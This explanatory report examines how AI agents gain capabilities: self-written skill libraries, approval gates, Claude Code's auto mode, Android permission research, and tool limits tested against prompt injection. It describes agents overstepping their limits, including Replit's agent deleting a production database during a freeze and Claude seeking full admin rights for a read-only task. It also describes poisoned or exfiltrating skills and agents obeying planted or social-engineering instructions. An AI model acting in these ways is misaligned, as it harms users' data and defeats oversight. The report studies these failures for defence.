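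Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". His statement supports the view that the agent had too much access. But neither his post nor Fortune's report mentions an "always allow" choice or a gradual widening of the agent's access. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used its built-in database, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. So the agent may have had this access from the start.

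The incident supports withholding access more than it shows that saved approvals are dangerous. The freeze was an instruction that left the agent able to change the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent that ignores a freeze while working on a development copy should be able to damage only that copy.

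## Who approves the skills an agent writes for itself?

A skill that an agent writes for itself usually remains after the task is over, whereas a permission granted during a task can end with it. The complaints agent that saved quick refunds as its standard procedure never asked for a new tool, so its owner could have reviewed every tool and every mid-task request and still missed the change.

### From one task to a saved skill

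Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change as agents gain experience. The systems skip or combine some stages, but for the complaints agent a full cycle might run like this:

1. The agent handles a complaint about a broken parcel, and the software records each step.
2. A language model reads the record and extracts a procedure: ask for a photo, check the order, issue a refund. It drops details such as the customer's name.
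3. The system tests the procedure or asks another model to judge it. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates tests and has the agent revise any skill that fails them.
4. The system stores the procedure as a new skill or merges it into an old one.
5. When a similar complaint arrives, the system finds the skill and adds it to the agent's prompt.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, write the update as

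Lₜ₊₁ = E(Lₜ, Qₜ, Tₜ)

where L is the library, Q is the latest batch of tasks, T is the record of how the agent did them, and E is the method that turns experience into skills. The formula has no term for a person's approval. A system that wants one has to add it.

### Why saving a skill is an expansion

Mao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer saves or shares code, and to save it as the team's standard. The hook sends the project's local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. This request is safe without the saved skill, but with it the agent writes a hook that sends the settings files out.

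The agent had the same tools on both days, but saving the skill was still a capability expansion because it extended an action that one user had requested to more people and more projects. On the second day, the agent sent the files for someone who had never asked.

In the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues separate permission to store information from permission to act on it. They give the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, this is only a stranger's claim. As a saved preference, it affects one user's orders, and as a general rule for the agent's work, it could affect every user's orders.

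Some systems give a skill still more influence after saving it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a "promotion agent" studies how often the main agent uses each skill and nominates some to become permanent instructions, which appear in every later prompt. Ordinary skills reach the main agent only when the software selects them for a task.

### What a gate should check

An admission gate decides whether the system may store a skill at all. A promotion gate decides whether something already learned may have a wider or more lasting role. Chen and colleagues set four conditions for a safe promotion:

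- Someone or something with the authority to do so has permitted the new role.
- The limits on the original experience, such as whose data it involved, still hold where the agent will use it.
- The system has kept the evidence against the procedure as well as the evidence for it.
- It is possible to trace the skill back to the experience it came from.

The gate should apply such conditions first and compare usefulness only among the candidates that pass. Otherwise a high score can be treated as permission. A skill that issues quick refunds would score very well on complaints closed per hour, but the owner can't tell from that score whether the agent may give money away without checking the order.

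Chen and colleagues also want the gate to record the candidates it considered, its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, the change in the agent's authority, and any failures left out of the decision. For instance, an agent that learns only from closed complaints never sees the customer who claimed three refunds for the same vase. The survey draws these requirements from reported failures, and nobody has yet tested them together as a complete defence.

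### Who decides in practice

*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a "maintainer" adds each proposed skill to a library, merges it into an existing skill or discards it. The maintainer is a language model with a prompt, not a person. It compares each candidate with the most similar skill in the library and rejects any that are too general or useful only once. This happens in the background while the user continues chatting.

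A person can open and edit the saved skills later, since they are ordinary text files. But AutoSkill's prompt instructs the model never to mention that it has retrieved a skill, so a user who gets an odd answer has no hint that a skill may be the cause.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses evidence from finished tasks to decide which skills enter an agent's library. The software splits each task into subtasks and works out why each one succeeded or failed. The agent may have followed a skill, found its own solution, or met a problem in its environment. The software may edit an existing skill or create a new one only after a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable. A person's feedback can count as evidence of success, but nobody approves the resulting skill.

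This selection seems to make skills more useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, SkillsVote raised the scores of three models by 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points when it learned during the test. A simpler method that turned finished tasks into skills without this analysis matched the largest gain but lowered the scores of the other two models, in one case by 4.1 points.

*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory robot whose new skills must succeed in at least 60% of their learning trials before they move on to validation. The robot then runs the whole laboratory procedure, and software checks the result of each step and whether the next step can follow. This second stage is essential because if each of 20 steps worked 60% of the time, independently and without retries, the robot would finish about one run in 27,000. In later tests, the finished skills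 had success rates of 84% to 100%.

People do much more in BioAgent than in the other two systems. They confirm what the procedure requires and demonstrate movements the robot can't work out, which took six hours for the first 20 skills. The software stores each accepted skill with its version, its scope and the evidence from validation. But Zhang and colleagues don't describe a person approving the finished skill.

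Two products do let users approve the skills an agent writes for itself. Gemini CLI's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Google's command-line agent that searches past sessions for recurring procedures and drafts skills from them. Each draft waits in an inbox for the user to approve or discard, and later sessions can't use it until it is approved. Hermes Agent also saves its own skills, but according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, they need approval only if the user has the approval gate on.

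| System | What admits a skill | A person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | A language model's judgement | Can inspect and edit skills afterwards |
| SkillsVote | Automated analysis of successful work | May supply feedback on results |
| BioAgent | 60% success in trials, then a full run | Confirms requirements and teaches movements |
| Gemini CLI | The user's approval | Approves or discards every draft |
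| Hermes Agent | The agent, or the user if the gate is on | Optional approval |

### A check for diverse sources

An attacker who can't edit the skill library may still be able to influence the experience the agent draws on to write skills. A dishonest customer could send the shop several complaints designed to make a bad procedure look like the one that works.

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) tests attacks of this kind. In one setting, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, a system learned from 30 records of past work, three of them from an attacker. All 25 poisoned skills got through when nothing checked their sources. The researchers then blocked all 25 by adding a check that rejects a skill if all its supporting evidence comes from one group of related records.

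The check rejects any skill that relies on a single group, and all 25 skills did, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The test also assumed that the software already had information about which records belonged together, but a real attacker could write from several accounts to make one source look like many. The test covered one family of attacks, on confidential information, with only a small control for harmless skills. It measured whether poisoned instructions entered a skill, not whether an agent then carried them out.

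The check could also reject good skills. If only one employee knows how to handle damaged antiques, everything the agent learns about them comes from one source. An agent with a single user would have the same problem with every skill. A shop could instead have a person review single-source skills and automatically reject only those from outside the company.

### Useful and unsafe at once

Mao and colleagues tested whether agents carry harm from one task to another through their skills. They paired four agents with several learning methods, including AutoSkill and SkillsVote, in 21 combinations. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any harm in the harmless tasks should have come from a skill.

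All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in the new session. In 12 of those 15, the agent also completed more of the harmless tasks than it did without learned skills. Someone who measured only completed tasks would have approved the skills in those 12 cases.

Evidence of success doesn't solve this problem, since an agent can also succeed at something harmful, such as sending passwords to an outsider. With SkillsVote, Claude Code caused harm in 18.7% of the new-session tasks, but OpenClaw did so in only 2.7%. With AutoSkill, the rates ranged from 14.7% to 29.3% across the four agents. Without learned skills, the rates were close to zero.

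Few agents would spend half their time on malicious tasks, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But in two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the average rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. Language models judged the outcomes, but on a sample of 450 they agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 94% of the time.

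A separate safety check reduces harm, but agents may also complete fewer harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, in which one model marks the unsafe passages in a new skill and another may delete or narrow them but never add text. The software later withdraws skills that it links to harmful results. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version designed to preserve useful steps, harm was 5.3% and agents completed 52.0% of harmless tasks. SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool, did slightly better than that version on both measures (4.7% and 60.0%), although its agents retrieved unsafe skills about twice as often.

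### Which skills a person should read

AutoSkill produced 1,858 skills from 22,511 long conversations, about one for every 12. A person who has two such conversations a day would get roughly five new skills a month and could read them all, but a company with thousands of users could not. Security researchers needed 15 to 30 minutes for each public skill. At that rate, reading all 1,858 would take about 460 to 930 hours, though many would go faster because they are short instructions about writing or programming.

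Skills also keep changing after the first review. One AutoSkill skill, for rewriting text in a professional tone, went through 34 revisions. Approval should apply to a particular version, so each revision needs another review. An approval screen that highlights the changes would save most of the work.

A person who reads a skill may still miss the problem. Mao and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and AutoSkill's averaged about 4. No human reviewers took part in the rating, so it only suggests that people would miss those steps.

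It makes sense to focus human review on skills that add access or have effects nobody can undo. The Git hook needs review because it sends files to a new address. The quick-refund skill adds no access, but it needs review too because money that leaves the shop is hard to recover. Review of a skill for rewriting text can wait, since a user sees the result before sending it and can delete the skill if it is bad.

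An agent shouldn't classify a skill it wrote. Chen and colleagues propose running the same test tasks with and without the new skill and comparing the agent's behaviour. If the skill leads the agent to use more powerful tools, skip a required confirmation or refuse fewer harmful requests, the system should narrow the skill, hold it back or send it for review. For the complaints agent, the tests might include an order that was never delivered and a customer with three earlier refunds. The comparison catches only behaviour that the tests trigger, so it would probably miss a harmful step that applies on one day a year.

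Criteria based on access and reversibility also miss some kinds of harm. Another AutoSkill example has the model act as a top psychological counsellor. The skill needs no tools and changes no records, but bad advice could hurt someone in distress. It includes an instruction to avoid diagnosing or recommending drugs, but a later revision could weaken that instruction without triggering either criterion. A company would need to add sensitive subjects to its list of reasons for review.

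### Harmless skills that combine

The stronger objection to selective review is that skills that are safe alone can be dangerous together, just as tools can. Suppose the complaints agent learns to save each day's orders in a shared folder so it can find them quickly. A month later it learns to send the contents of that folder to the courier. Each skill is reasonable when the agent writes it, but together they give the courier every customer's order history.

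Mao and colleagues tested a similar problem in nine of their 25 test sequences. The agent first learned a chain that collected, processed and sent data. It later needed only part of that chain for a harmless job, but might run the rest as well.

Software therefore has to check each new skill against those already in the library. Chen and colleagues describe ChainGuard, which traces how one skill's output could feed another and blocks installation of any skill that would complete a harmful chain. ChainGuard can't do anything about files the agent produced before the check. In the shop, it would have to detect that the folder contains private data, and the owner may be better able to judge that.

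Selective review can still work, but the software has to check what the agent could do with the whole library once the new skill is added. A person needs to see only the additions that change what the agent could do. The software has to repeat the check whenever the system merges two skills or revises one.

### Taking a skill back

Some bad skills will pass any approval check, so the system has to be able to withdraw them. AutoSkill numbers the versions of its skills. SafeEvolve's more cautious version can place a doubtful skill in reversible quarantine. Nous Research describes a "curator" in Hermes Agent that archives skills after 90 days without use, while a language model reviews the others and decides whether to keep, change, merge or archive them. Pinning a skill is a simple way for a user to make an approval last, because neither the curator nor the agent can change a pinned skill.

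However, age and disuse are poor signs of danger. The quick-refund skill would survive the curator's 90-day rule because the agent uses it every day.

Removing the skill may not remove the behaviour either. By the time the owner notices the refunds, the agent may have merged the procedure into its guide for angry customers and copied it into a summary that another agent reads. Chen and colleagues argue that a rollback has to cover everything derived from the original skill, and that the system should list any copies it could not check. They found little evidence on whether existing defences can do this. Meanwhile, the owner can limit the damage by taking away the refund tool, so that no copy of the skill can use it to issue refunds.

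## Do people review better before the task than during it?

Most of these designs depend on a person reading a request and judging it correctly. The case for pre-task review also assumes that people judge better before the agent starts than while it waits for an answer. Nobody has tested that assumption directly. There is good evidence that people are poor at approving single actions, but the evidence about decisions they make in advance is weaker and mixed.

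### A planted command

The best evidence on single actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

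The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, a feature in which a second model checks actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
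| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As Willison pointed out, the check still let 11% of the commands through. The testers caught only six of those 116 commands, so using both together would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Approval fatigue explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's block rate stayed level. Testers therefore missed most of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. One argument for pre-task review is that it asks people less often. These results suggest that this would help somewhat but would not by itself make people good reviewers.

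The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval could not damage anything they cared about. A developer might well read the same command more carefully if it targeted their own company's database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with its own automatic check, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to reverse, but a study by someone with no product to sell would be more convincing.

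### What the automatic check can judge

The article doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment. That count matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Earlier tests provide some evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff.

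File reads and edits inside the project skip the check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the second model, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers hide the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the second model to a bad decision, and hide tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

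The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, or only about nine actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could have said what they meant before the task, which would have given the check a clearer limit to enforce.

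Some of those 52 actions entered the collection because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work. The engineers wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, though the tester study suggests that few people do.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the modes weren't assigned at random. Developers may prefer manual approval when working on live systems, where mistakes would do more damage under any mode. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

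In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% when the models ran with no permission checks, so the good result was almost entirely due to the models' own resistance.

Anthropic announced the change on August 7, 2026. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On October 22, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week, and would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to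 production systems themselves.

Auto mode takes over per-action approval, but it doesn't assess whether the agent needed a tool. It can stop some attempts to expand an agent's capabilities as they happen. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

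### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is the most encouraging evidence for having people review before the work begins. Anthropic's older figure of 93% approval dates from March.

Users might pay more attention to a plan than to a permission prompt. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in terms of what the user wants, so the user can compare it with their own idea of the job. A permission prompt interrupts that job with a question about a line of code. In a related proposal by Wang and colleagues, before the agent starts, software would look for unclear points in the task description, or signs of excessive access, and ask the user about them while they are still thinking about what they want. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this on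 users.

However, people also reject plans because the agent chose the wrong software library, misunderstood the request or proposed too much work, so a rejection doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Suppose that 39 of 100 plans have ordinary flaws like these and one more would delete customer records. A user who rejects the 39 and approves the rest has a rejection rate of 39% but has missed the only dangerous plan. The testers' poor judgement became clear only because of a planted command, and nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in a plan.

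A plan is also easier to judge than a set of tools. A reviewer can tell whether they want an agent to "correct the totals on March invoices", but to judge "write access to the orders database" they have to imagine everything that could go wrong with it. The 39% figure therefore can't be applied to reviews of tool sets, which probably get less attention than plans do.

### Rules that allow almost anything

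When people decide in advance what an agent may do, many allow far too much. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them first.

Many of these rules have almost no limits. According to the article, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds as practically equivalent, since both let the agent run any code.

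The wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. On the first reading, 48% of active users have a nearly unlimited rule, which is almost everyone who has written one. Even on the second reading, about 24% of active users have such a rule and have given up most of the protection that the prompts were meant to provide.

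Anthropic found that 62% of users had, at least once, switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. And 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off, though a small number of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

These rules suggest that people don't always choose carefully when they decide about a whole class of actions at once, but they are an imperfect test of pre-task review. A developer who writes a rule allowing Python commands after the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon mostly wants the prompts to stop. The same person might choose differently if asked before starting what the task needs. Some developers may also not realise how much an interpreter can do, and a better approval screen could include that information.

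In auto mode, Claude Code now suspends the broadest rules so that the commands they cover are still checked. It restores those rules if the user switches modes. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, continue to apply.

### Permissions to share data

Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to make decisions in advance, without the pressure of unfinished work. Participants trained an imaginary assistant by telling it which personal data it could share in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each item, they could choose "always," "yes this time," "no this time," or "never." The researchers had already worked out which data each tool needed, so they could tell whether an answer allowed too much sharing or too little.

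No participant got every answer right, and only 18.7% were right at least 90% of the time. At least once, 97.0% of participants shared data that the task didn't need, and 91.1% withheld data that it did. Sharing too much was considerably more common. People were careful with obviously sensitive items, and withheld a Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where a task required it, but they were careless with items they didn't understand. They shared the name of a workspace unnecessarily 88.9% of the time.

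Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the agent needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. This is a reason for an approval screen to show which part of the task requires each tool, but an agent that wrongly lists a tool as necessary will often get it.

The study is limited as evidence about tools because the data and the assistant were imaginary, the session took about 18 minutes, and sharing a date of birth is easier to picture than granting shell access. Wu and colleagues also asked about privacy at the start to make participants more cautious, so people may share even more in ordinary use.

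They then trained a model to predict each person's decisions, so that an assistant could answer some requests on the user's behalf. The model was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its highest-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests. With no record of the person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%, which is worse than always answering "yes". Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, or 69.3%.

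The accuracy figures also measure agreement with users, who often share too much, so a perfect predictor would repeat all their mistakes. Anthropic's check is instead meant to block dangerous actions even if the user would have approved them. A model that predicts users' decisions could save them time, but it can't be expected to make their permissions safer.

### What happened on Android

Android has tried both approaches. Early versions showed people a list of everything an app could access, such as contacts, location or text messages, before they installed it. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. This is the closest large-scale precedent for reviewing a set of capabilities before use.

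Asking Android users to review an app's permissions before installing it worked badly. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, four of 24 people looked (17%), ten knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Only eight of 302 people (2.6%) correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions allowed.

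Three of the ten people who ignored the list said they used to look at it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so it rarely helped anyone tell a bad app from a good one. People can therefore stop paying attention to reviews before use too, if they see similar lists often enough and nothing ever seems to come of them.

Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Most people relied on other users' reviews, and Felt and colleagues suggested that an attentive minority could protect everyone else by writing about permissions in their reviews. A company that has one administrator approve tools for all its staff depends on a similar idea.

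In October 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while the app was running. A map app might ask for the phone's location when the user first tapped "find me". Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warned in *Android Permissions Remystified* that people may get used to security prompts if they see them too often and in harmless situations. Android limits the number of prompts by asking when an app first needs a permission instead of every time the app uses it.

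People seem to have engaged more with these requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days as they used their own phones. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests, often because they didn't use the feature or thought the app shouldn't need the permission, which is the reasoning behind least privilege. They denied 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they expected.

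The same study shows how hard it is to predict what software will need. At installation, participants ticked the permissions they thought an app required. They did best on location, where they correctly expected a request in 20% of cases. In another 68%, they expected a request that never came during the study, and in the remaining 12%, the app made a request they had not expected. Some of the expected requests may never have come because people didn't open the features that needed them. Still, someone who chose an agent's tools by similar guesswork would probably include many that it never uses.

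People also wanted narrower permissions than Android offered. When they granted a permission, they would have preferred to grant it temporarily 24% of the time. Android 11 later added one-time permission for location, microphone and camera. In the earlier *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, but may have granted the rest unwillingly.

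### Timing and reasons

None of this shows that asking later makes people choose better, because the phones, the apps and the screens changed along with the timing. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They built working imitations of 30 apps, each in four versions. The app asked for a permission either as soon as it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without giving a reason. Each of the 473 participants tried all four versions, each with a different app.

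People granted 74% of permissions when the request came early without a reason, and 92% when it came later with one. They felt better informed when given a reason, especially if the request came early. Timing affected how informed they felt only when no reason was given. Explaining why each tool is there could therefore make up for some of the context missing from an early review.

But this study measured how many permissions people granted and how they felt about it, without establishing which ones they should have refused. People can also feel informed without being informed. When the researchers asked what the reason had been, only 49% of the answers were at least partly correct. A persuasive explanation can raise approval for a bad request as easily as for a good one. Anthropic's engineers deal with this by hiding the agent's explanations from the automatic check, but a person who reads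 the agent's reasons for requesting a tool can still be swayed by them.

### How far phones resemble agents

The strongest similarity is that the reviewer wants to get on with something and first has to deal with a list of technical access rights. The 2012 results are a reason to doubt that an agent's user has reviewed a list of twenty tools just because they clicked to approve it.

Android later replaced a single decision about all of an app's permissions with a separate decision about each capability when the app first needed it. Once a user allows the camera, the app can generally take further pictures without asking. A runtime request on a phone is therefore much like giving a coding agent access to a database halfway through a task, rather than approving each query. Android's experience supports asking about a capability when the need for it arises, but provides almost no evidence for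 per-action approval.

The number of decisions also differs greatly. Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues each made about 21 decisions in 30 days, or less than one a day. Anthropic describes developers responding to prompts dozens or hundreds of times a day. Someone who thinks carefully about an occasional camera request may not give the same thought to the fortieth shell command of the day.

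Agents also make some parts of the decision harder. Other users' reviews of a map app are informative because the app does roughly the same thing for everybody, but an agent's needs depend on the task. A planted message can also make an agent use a permitted tool against its user. However, Android users in 2012 had to accept all of an app's permissions or none, while an agent's user can often remove the email tool and keep the rest, so a careful review can change what the agent is able to do.

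### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would give different groups of people the same tasks and the same risks and change only the kind of review. It would need at least four groups, with people assigned at random:

| Group | Before the task | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-task review | The person removes or narrows tools | Every permitted action runs |
| Per-action approval | The agent gets the full set | The person answers each prompt |
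| Both | The person removes or narrows tools | The person answers each remaining prompt |
| Automatic check | The agent gets the full set | Software judges each action |

A fifth group could combine pre-task review with the automatic check, a natural division of labour now that software can handle the individual actions.

For example, a developer wants an agent to find out why some invoices show the wrong total. The full set of tools might include ones for editing code, running tests and reading the orders table, plus two the task doesn't need, for sending email and changing live records. The agent would follow a script so that it attempted the same actions for every participant. If a participant had removed the email tool, the software would block the agent's attempt to send a message.

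The choice of risks could decide the result in advance. If every planted danger involved an unnecessary tool, pre-task review would have an unfair advantage, because reviewers who trimmed the tool list would avoid the danger without noticing it. Pre-task review could prevent almost none of the dangers if they all came from misusing a necessary tool, such as deleting the only copy of the invoice template with the code editor. A fair test needs both kinds, as well as harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps, such as copying orders into a folder and later making that folder public. Most tasks should contain no danger, as in ordinary work.

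The main measure would be how much harm occurred, since a person can prevent harm without recognising it. The researchers should also record how many tasks the agent finished, how many safe actions people blocked, how long reviews took and how much unnecessary access remained at the end. Otherwise a group that refused everything would appear to have done best.

The group that does both reviews is the hardest to predict. Removing tools before the task should mean fewer prompts during it, which might leave people with more attention for each prompt. But people who expect a second chance to catch a problem may take less care in the first review. Participants should also return for many tasks over several weeks, because the Android users who stopped reading permission lists did so over time, and a single session wouldn't show that kind of change.

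The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose each person faces one planted danger and per-action approval catches 13.6% of these dangers, as in Anthropic's test. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 20%, at the 5% significance level, would require about 530 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,100 in total. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 100 per group. Anthropic's study already had a test environment, more than a thousand testers and a way to show a dangerous command without running it, so adding a group that reviewed the tool list first would be practical.

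## Does giving an agent fewer tools reduce harm?

Even a reviewer who chose tools perfectly would achieve little if agents with fewer tools did just as much harm. Researchers can test this without reviewers by limiting an agent's tools, attacking the agent, and measuring how many attacks succeed and how much work it still finishes.

### What to measure

Several measures are useful here:

- **Unauthorised actions** are things the agent does that its user did not permit, whatever the cause.
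- **Attack success** is the share of planted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.
- **Task completion** is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes, either in normal conditions or under attack.
- **Needless refusals** are legitimate actions that the limits block.
- **Unused access** is access the agent holds without needing it. *CreepScope* (2026) separates access that the task never required from access the agent has finished using but still holds.

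*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) counts both granting too much access and refusing access that a task needs as failures. Scoring agents only on how often attacks succeed would favour an agent with no tools.

Suppose the complaints agent has its four usual tools and a fifth for redirecting parcels, left over from an earlier job. It receives 100 emails. Sixty need only a reply, and 30 need a refund as well. The other ten come from attackers. Four ask the agent to redirect a parcel, three ask for a refund, and three ask for another customer's address. Assume the agent handles every genuine complaint correctly but also obeys every attacker if it has the tools to do so.

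| Tools removed | Genuine complaints resolved | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Parcel redirection | 90 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Parcel redirection and refunds | 60 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
| Parcel redirection, refunds and replies | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

Removing the parcel redirection tool has no downside, because the agent doesn't need it for any complaint. Removing the refund tool halves the remaining harm but leaves 30 customers without their money. The last three attacks use the reply tool, which the agent needs for every complaint.

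### Attacks on agents with fewer tools

The most direct test comes from *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, November 2026), which ran banking and workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. In one version, the agent could call every function. In the other, seL4, a small operating system kernel, blocked any function that the current task didn't need. The model received the same list of functions in both versions, so only its access differed.

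Successful attacks fell from 358 of 747 runs (48%) without limits to 52 (7%) with them. The model tried 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have access to, and seL4 blocked all of them. But the limits may not explain the whole drop. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded without limits, seL4 stopped 233 by blocking a function the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a block, for example because the model ignored the planted instruction that time.

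When there was no attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the limits and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used only 37 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real drop in task completion.

Alhindi took each task's permitted functions from AgentDojo's solution to that task, which is the best case for limiting tools. An owner who chooses tools for a month of complaints has to allow every tool that any of them might need. The agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that attackers can fool easily.

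Limiting an agent's actions helps less when its model already resists attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition, in which two 2026 models resisted every attack on their own. A strict list of permitted actions therefore couldn't lower attack success, but it cut task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

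Other recent models are still vulnerable without the protection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) found in *AGENTCAP* that 33.2% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. None succeeded once their software checked each tool call against a set of access rules.

### Roles in a simulated company

Limits also matter when an ordinary user pressures an agent. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues tested this in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (May 2026). They work for Skilder, which sells the system they tested.

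Skilder groups skills and tools into roles, such as "Tier 1 Support" and "System Admin". The agent starts with a short catalogue of roles and loads a role's tools when it needs them. The catalogue stays fixed for the session, so an agent in a support session can't load the administrator's tools, even if a user persuades it to try.

The study compared three arrangements: an agent with all 15 tools from the start, a coordinator that passes work to specialist agents, and Skilder. Each of six models ran 13 scenarios, the three on company policy five times each and the others ten times each.

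In one scenario, a user claimed to have a manager's verbal approval and demanded that a support agent delete some accounts. The agent with all the tools deleted accounts in 23 of 60 runs. Specialist agents deleted accounts in three runs when the coordinator could reach the administrator specialist, and in none when it could not. Withholding the administrator's tools with Skilder also prevented any deletions.

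| Type of scenario | Runs per arrangement | All tools | Specialist agents | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within limits | 240 | 31.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| Following company policy | 90 | 68.9% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| Work that spans roles | 120 | 75.0% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary support work | 240 | 95.4% | 87.9% | 82.5% |

The 31.3% score overstates the danger of giving an agent all the tools. Stettler and colleagues counted every run of the deletion scenario as a failure because the agent could reach the administrator's tools, even though it behaved safely in 35 of the 60 runs. If those 35 runs counted as passes, its score would be about 46%, which is still only half of Skilder's.

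The last row shows that the models completed fewer ordinary tasks with Skilder than with all the tools. Almost all of the difference came from two models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to load the right role. The other four completed 157 of 160 ordinary tasks with Skilder and 159 with all the tools.

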